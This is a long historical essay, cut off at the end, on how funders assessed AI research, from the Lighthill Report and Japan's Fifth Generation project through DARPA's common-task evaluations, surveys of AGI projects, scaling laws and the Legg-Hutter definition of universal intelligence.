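In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, wanted an expensive American computer, and its AI researchers were quarrelling among themselves. The council's chairman turned to an outsider, James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow who had no background in AI.

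Lighthill (1973) based the *Lighthill Report*, which he called a highly personal view, on two months of reading, letters and conversations. He thanked 51 people by name, including Marvin Minsky, Terry Winograd and John McCarthy, so he almost certainly heard the field's own case. But he relied on what people wrote and told him, whereas ALPAC had measured costs and tested readers.

He sorted the research into three categories:

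- Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical.
- Category C uses computers to study the central nervous system, for instance by modelling a part of the brain.
- Category B, which Lighthill called both "bridge" and "building robots", covers machines that imitate human abilities such as seeing, conversing and solving puzzles, without doing a useful job and without explaining the brain.

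Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and brain research, though less than people had hoped. He saw no clear independent purpose for the third category, building robots, so he judged it by what it contributed to the other two and concluded that it was failing.

Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 10 choices at each step, there are a million possible sequences of 6 steps and a trillion of 12. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Programs avoid this by using human knowledge to ignore most of the choices, but someone has to put that knowledge in, and it covers only one kind of problem. Lighthill gave the example of chess, where after 25 years of work the best programs played like a decent English county player. He credited most of that to the people who had told the computer what a good position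 looks like.

Lighthill had read Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU and admired it so much that he added a postscript about it. Some researchers had told him that the program restored their faith in AI as a unified subject. He replied that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for slow conversation about a table top, and that the combinatorial explosion would make it extremely hard to extend the program to a wider world. Winograd said something similar two years later. On the point most important to a government looking for early general AI, Lighthill wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

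He gave no detailed costings and left decisions on particular projects to the council, but the effect was severe. British universities and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and only a few places, such as Edinburgh and Sussex, kept substantial groups. By contrast, membership of the main American professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978, according to the historian Thomas Haigh.

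### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought Lighthill's categories had determined the verdict in advance. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* mainly objects that they leave no room for what AI researchers mainly do, or should do. He thought AI was the study of how to represent information and solve problems, regardless of who or what solves them. A chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of nerve cells or transistors. If such a science exists, it makes no sense to judge it only by its usefulness to factory automation and brain research. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose comments the council published with the report, made the same objection by proposing that the letter B should stand for "basic".

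McCarthy also answered Lighthill's point that conventional engineering already landed aircraft automatically, and better than pilots did. He replied that these aircraft had radio signals to guide them to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. A machine would need AI to find and land on an unprepared dirt strip with potholes and perhaps cows on it. AI will almost always look bad when compared with the best special-purpose device at that device's own job, because generality has no value when the test conditions never vary.

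McCarthy also criticized his own field. Much AI work, he wrote, had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something for the first time and writes a paper announcing it, often without explaining how the program works. He complained that a professional newsletter printed the scores of computer chess games as if the programs were human players whose inner workings nobody could examine. Researchers could tell from a score which program had won, but they needed to know why the loser had missed the right move. He judged AI to be only moderately successful so far, progressing faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences.

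The underlying disagreement is about whether anyone can study general intelligence by itself. Lighthill's side of the argument held up better for the rest of the century. He reported, with evident sympathy, the view that highly general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before 2000, and none appeared. Some researchers had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and an official who believed them would have been badly misled.

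His more specific judgements were less accurate. He called recognising handwritten characters completely out of reach and dismissed large spending on recognising ordinary speech as wholly wasted. He was looking 25 years ahead, to 1997. By then banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, shops sold dictation software, and Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion. These were narrow successes, so they fit his view that AI would advance by specialising. But he also expected AI to split permanently into separate subjects and general-purpose work to gradually lose its funding. Instead, one general method, training large neural networks, eventually took over translation, speech and vision.

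McCarthy, Lighthill's most eminent critic, did not foresee this either. He hoped for better ways of writing knowledge into programs, and he thought it implausible that groups of artificial nerve cells would learn much without some additional organisation. If the council had followed McCarthy instead of Lighthill, it would have kept general AI research alive in Britain but probably spent little on neural networks.

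### Japan's Fifth Generation and its rivals

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. Engineers usually distinguished the first four generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. The fifth would run many processors at once and reason by logic. Users would state facts and rules and ask a question, and the machine would prove the answer. The planners wanted a prototype that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as an ordinary workstation of the time. They also hoped that the machines would work out what people wanted and do it, so that nobody had to write detailed programs.

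Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). About 100 young engineers worked on it. Its announcement helped prompt other governments to spend more than that. The United States Defense Department started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response, and spent about $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence, including tanks meant to drive themselves. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. Britain, which had lost faith in AI after the Lighthill report, ran the £350 million Alvey Programme from 1984 to 1990.

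Goertzel and Pitt's AGI Sputnik would only have to convince policymakers that AGI is near, and Japan's Fifth Generation project came close to testing that idea. Japan had recently overtaken Western firms in cars and consumer electronics, so its plans for computers were easy to believe, and foreign governments reacted to them before there was a machine to examine. The alarm proved false, because although the project built working parallel computers, ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they outperformed its special hardware. The American tank project failed too, but the same initiative produced a planning program that helped to organise military transport in the Gulf War and, by some accounts, saved enough to repay everything DARPA had ever spent on AI.

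People still disagree about whether the Japanese government got what it paid for in the Fifth Generation project. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals, that Japan's computer industry did not want its technology, and that the government was offering the software free to anyone, even foreigners (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The same month, the London computer scientist Treleaven called the project a major success and praised its effect on Japanese software research (*Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, 1992). MITI's own review committee also reported major contributions, though it had an interest in justifying the expense.

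Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics apply the wrong standard, because the aim was basic research for the benefit of the world and never commercial advantage. Ehud Shapiro, a visiting foreign computer scientist, had described the purpose in much the same way in 1983, when he wrote that Japan wanted to answer the charge that it only exploited other countries' ideas, so this defence is not merely an excuse invented afterwards. But when a project promises both a revolutionary machine and a contribution to knowledge, its defenders can nearly always claim that it delivered the second. MITI had a clear target for inferences per second but no comparable target for intelligence, so nobody could settle the argument by checking a result.

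Treleaven also defended the choice of logic, arguing that there was no alternative in 1982 and that neural networks were still at least seven years away. He noticed that Japan's next research plan was almost identical to the old one, with neural networks in place of logic. MITI moved some of its support to neural networks in the 1990s. This turned out to be the winning approach, but the computers and data needed to make the most of it were still some twenty years away, and Japan gained no lasting lead.

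### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, the critic of IBM's "cat-scale" simulation, led the project. Its stated aims included simulating the brain on supercomputers, improving treatment for brain disease and designing new kinds of computer. It also appears on later lists of AGI projects.

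The Commission had consulted expert reviewers and held a long competition, but many neuroscientists thought the project's central goal made no sense yet. Nobody knew enough about how nerve cells connect to say what a correct simulation would contain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. A mediation committee largely accepted their criticism the next year, and Markram lost management control. The project turned toward building databases, brain atlases and computing tools for other researchers. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, having produced useful neuroscience but no simulated human brain. A successor called EBRAINS now maintains the tools.

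The facts supported the critics who objected in 2014, and most of those facts were available before the Commission made its choice. Reviewers can easily overlook such facts when an application describes a distant goal and a lot of sensible work along the way. In this case, the work was worth funding, but it was not a reason to believe the project would reach its goal.

### The common task method

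The American defence agencies found a different way to judge research because John Pierce had made the old way so hard to defend. In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in an acoustics journal. He compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused its researchers of using deceit to sell glamour. He complained that they built one system after another without learning anything the next team could rely on. He doubted that a machine could follow ordinary speech without nearly a native speaker's knowledge of the language.

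From 1971 to 1976, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, paid several teams to build programs that understood speech. The most successful, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, did well largely because its programmers had built in a map of the sentences that a speaker could say. DARPA had hoped for a system that a pilot could talk to, and felt that the researchers had duped it. Each team had also demonstrated its system on its own subject matter, so no one could compare the systems fairly.

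Funding returned in the mid-1980s under Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) credits him with a proposal that emphasised evaluation, which protected it from Pierce's charge of glamour and deceit. Church thinks no other sort of programme could have obtained American funding at the time. People now usually call Wayne's approach the common task method.

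The funder chooses one task for every team, such as turning recorded speech into text, and one measure of success that a computer can calculate. Every team trains its system on the same recordings, which come with correct transcripts. The examiners hold back another set of recordings. On a fixed date they release these without the transcripts, and the teams run their systems and send in the results within a few days or weeks. A neutral body scores every team with the same program. For speech this was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, which had no product to sell. The teams then meet to explain what they did, and the next year they do it again, often with a harder task.

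The usual measure for speech is the word error rate. The scoring program lines up a system's output with the correct transcript and counts the words that the system replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or wrongly added (*I*). It divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If a speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "the cat sat on a mat today", it has replaced one word and added one. That is two errors for six spoken words, an error rate of 33 percent. The measure is crude, since it counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "um". But a team can't improve its score by charming the evaluators, and it can prove even a one-tenth improvement.

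The early tasks were easy by later standards. According to Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development*, DARPA's programme used one collection of recordings, Resource Management, for five years before replacing it with one that had unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. By 1998 NIST was testing systems on three hours of randomly selected radio and television news. The hardest of the well-known tests was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on a set topic. IBM's recogniser got about 43 percent of the words wrong on such calls in 1995 and about 15 percent in 2004. In 2016 a Microsoft system made fewer errors than the professional transcribers the company tested on the same calls. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* puts the transcribers' error rate at 5.9 percent.

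That fall, over about twenty years, is the best evidence against Pierce's claim that speech researchers did not build on one another's work. Because everyone used the same data and had to explain their methods, a technique that helped one team was usually in its rivals' systems by the following year. This arrangement also protected the funder, because an official who knew nothing about acoustics could see from a table whether the programme was making progress.

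### What a hidden test can catch

The common task method guards well against most of the ways a demonstration can mislead. A developer cannot choose flattering examples, as the Georgetown team did in 1954, because someone else picks them. Nor can it prepare answers in advance, because only the examining body has seen the questions. A suggestive name or a robot's friendly face does not affect the score. If a team exaggerates, readers can check its claims against its score, which is listed in the same table as every other team's.

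In the speech evaluations, teams normally ran the test on their own computers, so a dishonest team could in principle have paid a typist to transcribe the recordings. The deadline, the meeting afterwards and the risk of disgrace discouraged this, but an examiner can rule it out only by watching the machine work.

The test also has to stay secret. In 2016 Microsoft announced human parity on Switchboard recordings from NIST's 2000 evaluation. Researchers had been publishing results on those recordings for years, so they were no longer a hidden test, and Microsoft did the scoring itself. This doesn't suggest cheating, but sixteen years of adjustments that happen to help on the same few hours of speech can make a system look better than it would on a new recording.

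The announcement's human standard was also a problem. Another research group used several transcribers and a more careful procedure and found a human error rate of 5.1 percent, as Microsoft acknowledged when it announced a new milestone the next year. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) corrected mistakes in the official transcripts, departed from the official scoring rules, and found that even ordinary commercial systems could score below 5 percent. Small differences in score mean very little when a system makes about as many mistakes as the transcripts used to grade it.

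### The driving challenges

DARPA's most public use of a common task took place in the Mojave Desert. Congress had asked the armed forces to develop driverless vehicles, and in March 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a 142-mile course fastest within a time limit. Nobody could ride in the vehicle or steer it remotely, and the teams received the exact route only about two hours before the start. Fifteen vehicles set off, and the best of them, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after 7.4 miles.

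DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005, over 132 miles. This time five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 starters went further than the best vehicle had the year before.

It would have been nearly impossible for a company to fake a result in these races with a hidden driver or a rehearsed route, because officials set the course, sealed off the road and followed the vehicles. The results were also clear without an expert committee. The machines were plainly not ready in 2004, but the 2005 race showed that they were not hopeless. The two prizes totaled only $3 million, though the teams and their sponsors spent a good deal more of their own money.

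The 2005 race still established only a limited result. Stanley crossed a desert without meeting traffic, pedestrians or traffic lights, and it followed a long list of map coordinates that DARPA had supplied. It could not have driven across Los Angeles or done a task unrelated to driving, such as filing a tax return. McCarthy had written in his reply to Lighthill that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would need AI. The desert course was a step towards such an environment, but the organisers still controlled much of it.

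### Generality and promise

The same limitation applies to the speech tests. A word error rate on telephone calls measures performance only on telephone calls, and even a small change in the task can greatly affect the result. The transcribers in *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* got 5.9 percent of the words wrong when strangers discussed a set topic, but 11.3 percent when friends and relatives chatted freely. Speech engineers used to estimate that systems made two to four times as many errors in everyday use as in an official evaluation. Even a system that transcribed every kind of speech perfectly would still be narrow AI, because it could not answer the simplest question about what it had transcribed.

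When teams compete on a common task, special knowledge of that task, like Harpy's map of possible sentences, is often the quickest way to raise the score. Lighthill had observed that AI programs succeeded when their makers put in a great deal of knowledge about one domain, and an annual contest on one domain encourages teams to do this. Adding more tasks helps, but it does not remove the problem. If a funder announces ten tasks, teams can build ten programs and combine them into one system, which would satisfy the rules and get a high average without any ability to learn an eleventh task.

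Scores are also a poor guide to how promising a new approach is, because it may take years to beat a mature one. Through the 1990s and 2000s, the leading speech recognition systems relied on statistical models of how one sound follows another. Several groups tried neural networks on the same tasks, but these rarely came first. A funder who kept only each year's winners would have dropped them. In 2011, researchers at Microsoft used a neural network with many layers to cut errors on telephone speech by about a third. Because other laboratories knew and trusted the test, most of them switched to neural networks within a few years.

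## Could the successful AGI projects have been picked out in 2017 or 2020?

A government that wanted to back or supervise AGI projects in 2017 could have started from a list. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, identified 45 projects that November. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 in 37 countries. Neither survey predicted which projects would succeed. By 2026 the leaders are clear enough to ask whether an official with these lists could have picked them out using only information public at the time.

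### Who got onto the lists

For both surveys, the researchers searched the web, earlier technical surveys, and the journal and conference proceedings of the small research community that calls its subject AGI. In 2020 they added Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. After this wider search, Fitzgerald and colleagues revised the 2017 count to at least 70 active projects. The first survey had missed 25 of them, including six that had no public presence at the time. In 2020, 57 of the 70 were still active, along with 15 new projects.

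A project counted as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a blog post that showed no progress. Uber AI Labs counted although Uber had already shut it down. Astrum, a company founded in 2019 to make AGI "a reality within the next decade", counted although its founder had taken a job elsewhere and it may have had no full-time staff left. The survival of 57 out of 70 projects therefore shows that AGI projects are persistent, but is little evidence of whether they were making progress.

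The 2020 survey has a separate list of 39 projects that claimed an interest in AGI but showed little or no work on it. They include a program that plays checkers, a library of date and time functions, and an assistant called Lisa that its makers said was powered by AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some of these developers used the term to attract attention.

The surveyors left out groups that did only deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to examine individually, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. The rule excluded Google Brain as "not sufficiently focused on AGI", although its researchers had helped invent the transformer in 2017, the neural network design on which nearly all the leading language models now rely. The surveyors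 also looked carefully at Alibaba and found no AGI project, but its Qwen models later became some of the most widely used in the world. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the picture would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

Other leading laboratories did not exist yet, so even a perfect assessment of the 72 projects could not have picked them out. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all date from 2023.

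### What became of the projects

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted projects by size, mainly by number of full-time staff. Small projects had about 5 people or fewer, small-medium ones up to 15, medium ones up to 30, medium-large ones up to 50, and large ones more than 50. Thirty of the 72 projects were small and only four were large: Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI. The table tracks 15 projects of different sizes and methods.

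| Project | Approach | Size in 2020 | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Neural networks, learning by trial and error | Large | Merged with Google Brain in 2023; makes the Gemini models |
| OpenAI | Neural networks, large language models | Large | Released ChatGPT in 2022; makes the GPT models |
| Blue Brain | Detailed simulation of a mouse brain | Large | Ended in 2024; a nonprofit took over its tools |
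| Human Brain Project | Brain simulation and neuroscience | Large | Ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain |
| Vicarious | Brain-inspired software for robots | Medium-large | Sold to a robotics company owned by Alphabet in 2022 |
| Microsoft Research AI | Mixed | Medium-large | Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer and also built models of its own |
| CommAI (Facebook) | Agents that learn through communication | Medium | Facebook, now Meta, turned to large language models |
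| Cyc | Common-sense rules written by hand | Medium | Remained a specialised commercial product |
| OpenCog | Several methods combined | Medium | Its developers began rebuilding it as Hyperon |
| Sanctuary AI | Humanoid robots | Medium | Kept building robots; both founders left in 2024 |
| Baidu Research | Mostly deep learning | Small-medium | Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot in 2023 |
| Tencent AI Lab | Mostly deep learning | Small-medium | Tencent launched its Hunyuan models in 2023 |
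| HTM (Numenta) | A theory of the human neocortex | Small-medium | Work continued in a small nonprofit |
| NARS | Reasoning from incomplete knowledge | Small-medium | Remained a university research project |
| ORBAI | Brain-like networks | Small | Missed its target of AGI by 2025 |

Two of the listed projects, DeepMind and OpenAI, clearly succeeded if success means making some of the most general AI systems of 2026, which is a lower standard than building AGI. Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and Tencent are harder to classify. All four now make large language models, but mostly because they changed direction after OpenAI showed what such models could do, not because their listed projects worked.

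### Ambition, publications and likeness to the brain

Stated ambition was nearly useless as a sign of success, because almost every project on the list had it. Some of the least successful projects made the boldest statements. In 2016 a company in Oregon called Kimera announced that its assistant, Nigel, was "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology". Another American company, Intelligent Artifacts, claimed to have built a true AGI. The leader of NARS had suggested in 2011 that it might reach human level by 2021. OpenAI and DeepMind were ambitious too, so dismissing every project that made bold claims would not have helped an official much either. Google Brain made no such promise, so an official who looked for stated ambition would have missed it.

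Publication records were more useful for ruling out hobbyists than for identifying the successful projects. DeepMind published a great deal, but so did university projects that had been running for decades. Soar, a general model of human problem-solving, dates from 1981, and the team behind SNePS, a language and reasoning system, had been publishing since 1969. Prizes from fellow specialists did not help much. Sigma won awards at the AGI conferences of 2011 and 2012, and Xapagy, a program for reasoning about stories, won a prize for the best AGI idea in 2014. By 2020 Xapagy was inactive, and Fitzgerald and colleagues had decided that it was narrow AI.

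None of the projects that tried to copy the brain closely is among today's leaders. The neural networks of OpenAI and DeepMind resemble a brain only loosely, and their designers changed them whenever something less brain-like worked better. Likeness to the brain had seemed a reasonable sign because the brain is the only proven example of general intelligence. At least a dozen of the 72 projects used the brain as a guide. Numenta called neuroscience the fastest path to general intelligence, and public funders paid for two of the four largest projects partly on similar grounds.

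### Demonstrations and size

Impressive demonstrations did point to the right laboratories. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and an OpenAI system beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Both were real contests against opponents trying to win. But Tencent also had a program that beat top players at a popular video game in 2019, and said it would help the company towards AGI. Like Deep Blue, which played only chess, each of these systems was limited to one game. The victories were useful evidence that a laboratory had talented people and a lot of computers, but by themselves they were not evidence of generality.

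A demonstration on several tasks could also mislead. In 2013 a physicist released a video of Entropica, a program that appeared to work in several quite different domains. Some journalists called it a breakthrough on the way to AGI, other AI researchers criticised it, and a few observers suspected a hoax. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign of activity after that year.

Project size was a surprisingly good predictor of success. An official who chose the four largest projects in 2020 would have picked both OpenAI and DeepMind, plus two failures. Someone choosing 4 of the 72 at random would have picked both about once in 426 tries. This sign was already available in 2017, when the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute named DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI as the three largest projects.

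There are good reasons to judge projects by size, because money buys researchers and computers, and the winning method needed enormous numbers of computers. But size partly reflects what other people already believe. The surveyors also counted a project's achievements when they judged its size, which makes the comparison a little circular. They called size a rough and possibly misleading proxy for ability, and warned that a small group might build AGI first by luck. An official who relied on size could not have told DeepMind from Blue Brain, and would have ignored Anthropic in its first months, when it was a small group that had just left OpenAI.

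### Scaling laws

The most informative early sign was the relation between a system's performance and the resources used to train it. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), published by researchers at Baidu a month after Baum's survey, measured how neural networks' errors fell as they received more training data. In language, vision and speech, the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage. This was an incomplete guide for planning a larger system because, as *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out, such studies showed that a power law existed but gave no way to predict how well a particular model would do.

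In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, provided much of what was missing. They worked mostly at OpenAI and trained transformers to predict the next piece of a text. Their measure was the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the piece that actually comes next. They varied the amount of text, the training compute and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. With enough text, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* in this way:

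*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the study, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among 10 equally likely pieces of text. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, which reduces the 10 options to about 9. The corresponding exponent for compute is 0.050, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as diminishing returns, with each doubling of model or data size lowering the loss by only a few percent.

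The result was remarkably regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a slowdown at the top, though they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A laboratory could therefore use small experiments to estimate what a large one would achieve. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that models needed much more text for their size than the original result recommended, but performance still improved predictably with scale.

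A lower loss is not the same as a useful ability. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as large as Kaplan's biggest. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task. With GPT-3, a user typed an instruction and usually between 10 and 100 examples, and the model attempted the next case without any change to its parameters.

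Across 42 benchmarks, average accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the model received examples. GPT-3 could unscramble words, add three-digit numbers and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. It scored 71.2 percent on a set of trivia questions, which matched or beat systems trained specially for that test. It did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues found that a few benchmarks had probably leaked into the training text, and they marked or withheld those results. They left open whether the model learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks from its training.

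GPT-3 was much better evidence of generality than a victory at Go, because one system did many jobs that nobody had built it for. The survey team collected most of its data between June and September 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared, yet the survey's entry on OpenAI does not mention the model. The omission is understandable, because the team was recording goals, funding and safety work and had decided not to judge technical progress. But an official who read only the survey would have missed the year's best evidence of generality.

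### What the sceptics said

Many experts who looked at GPT-3 were unimpressed. In August 2020 Gary Marcus, whose start-up had become Uber AI Labs, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of its failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, they gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. That October Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much".

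The sceptics described GPT-3 accurately but were wrong to treat its mistakes as evidence about its successors. Larger models with better training stopped making errors like the grape-juice one, and the trend across model sizes was a better guide to this than any list of one model's failures. LeCun's comparison is harder to judge because developers later added much besides scale, such as training on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. But they added these to large language models and did not have to start again with a different kind of system.

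An official in 2020 could have asked every project how its system's performance would change with ten times the compute. OpenAI could have answered with a graph of performance against compute. More compute would not have given Cyc more common-sense rules, and it would have given Blue Brain a bigger simulation without any measured gain in intelligence.

The question has two weaknesses. Baidu's researchers had found similar curves for speech recognition, which is narrow AI, so such curves are a useful sign only alongside evidence of breadth. The question also identifies a promising method rather than a promising project. Baidu published first but did not take the lead. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Mann all left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and anyone with enough money could read their papers and use the same method.

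### Why a good test would still mostly flag the wrong projects

With an imagined 2 genuine projects in 1,000, even a very accurate panel of experts was wrong about most of those it flagged. The odds are better on a list of 72, but still not good. Suppose that 2 of the 72 projects were genuine, and that an official had a test that was right 90 percent of the time in both directions. It would flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 genuine projects on average, and 70 × 0.1 = 7 of the others. The chance that a flagged project is genuine is then

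1.8 / (1.8 + 7) ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. If the official also had to examine the 39 projects that merely professed AGI, the false alarms would rise to about 11 and the chance would fall to one in seven.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody had a test with a known accuracy, and we count two successes only with hindsight. As far as anyone knew in 2020, the number might have been zero or ten. If Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent also count as successes, the same test flags 5.4 genuine projects and 6.6 others, so a flagged project has a 45 percent chance of being genuine. An official's uncertainty about how many genuine projects exist can therefore matter as much as the quality of the test.

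A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. If projects had to pass both, 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 genuine projects and 70 × 0.01 = 0.7 others would pass, so about 70 percent of those that passed would be genuine. The chance of missing each genuine project would rise to 19 percent. Independent tests are hard to find, however. Large staffs, long publication lists and spectacular demonstrations all tend to come from having money, so an official who counts them as three separate signs may only be measuring a project's budget.

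## Does any scientific definition of general intelligence yield a measurement?

A direct measurement of an AI system's general intelligence would be better evidence than a large staff or a famous victory, and researchers have proposed several. The most exact definition describes a quantity that nobody can calculate. Later definitions produce scores, but the scores depend heavily on which abilities the designers chose to include and how they averaged the results.

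### The Knoxville workshop

The inconclusive meeting of AGI experts that Goertzel and Pitt cited took place at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009. Goertzel organised it with Itamar Arel, an engineer there. According to the Foresight Institute's *AGI roadmap meeting*, the group wanted milestones and metrics for judging progress, and did not need to establish that human-level AI was possible.

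Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the outcome in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They could describe the goal, a system that learns to match or exceed human performance across the full breadth of intellectual abilities. They had more trouble agreeing on how to reach it, because participants tended to favour the road map that suited the system they were already building. Adjodah and Hadley (2015), in *Measuring the Progress of AI*, quote the group's admission that it had started without a "commonly agreed upon target result". They also note that a design that meets some of the requirements for human-level AI may be impossible to extend to the rest, a difficulty that would have remained even with an agreed target.

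Adams and colleagues settled for outlining the field with several scenarios, so that researchers with different designs could each start somewhere. In one, a system learns to play unfamiliar video games. In others, it learns what a child learns at preschool or school, or understands stories. In the best-known scenario, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains.

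The video-game scenario soon showed the weakness of such milestones. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from only the screen and the score, and it played most of them about as well as a professional games tester or better. But DeepMind trained a fresh copy for each game, and a copy that had mastered one could not play the next. The scenario provided no way to tell how much progress toward AGI this was, if any.

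### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already published a definition in 2007 that needed no list of human tasks. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The letter *π* stands for the agent, a complete rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The letter *μ* stands for an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it is at most 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment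 a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves with each extra bit of an environment's complexity. It keeps the infinite sum finite and, in the spirit of Occam's razor, makes simple environments count most.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze whose shortest program is 3 bits long and a card game whose shortest program is 5 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A collects 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, so its intelligence is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. Agent B collects 0.4 in the maze and a perfect 1 in the card game, which gives 0.4/8 + 1/32, or about 0.081. Agent A is more intelligent, mainly because it does better in the simpler environment.

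Nobody can carry out this calculation for all environments, because there are infinitely many of them and because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. If one could, a programmer could use it inside a second program that searches through all environments until it finds one with a complexity above a billion bits, and then simulates it. The second program would be much shorter than a billion bits, but it would simulate that environment, so the environment's complexity could not be above a billion bits. Finding a short program for an environment proves that the environment's complexity is no greater than the program's length, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter program does not exist.

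The choice of reference machine causes a more serious problem for anyone who wants to rank projects. Some programming languages have a built-in command for shuffling cards, and others have one for drawing mazes. Suppose the card game takes 2 bits on another machine and the maze takes 6. The weights become 1/4 and 1/64, so agent A's score falls to about 0.064 and agent B's rises to about 0.256. B now scores four times as high as A, although neither agent has changed.

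Legg and Hutter knew about this dependence. A standard theorem limits how much *K* can change between two machines, since a program that translates one machine's language into the other's has a fixed length. But a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any program that acts as an agent, however foolish, someone can design a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. The formula allows such a machine, perverse as it is. On it, the simplest environments reward an agent as long as it behaves exactly as the foolish program would, and never reward it again after the first departure.

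### A version that someone could sit

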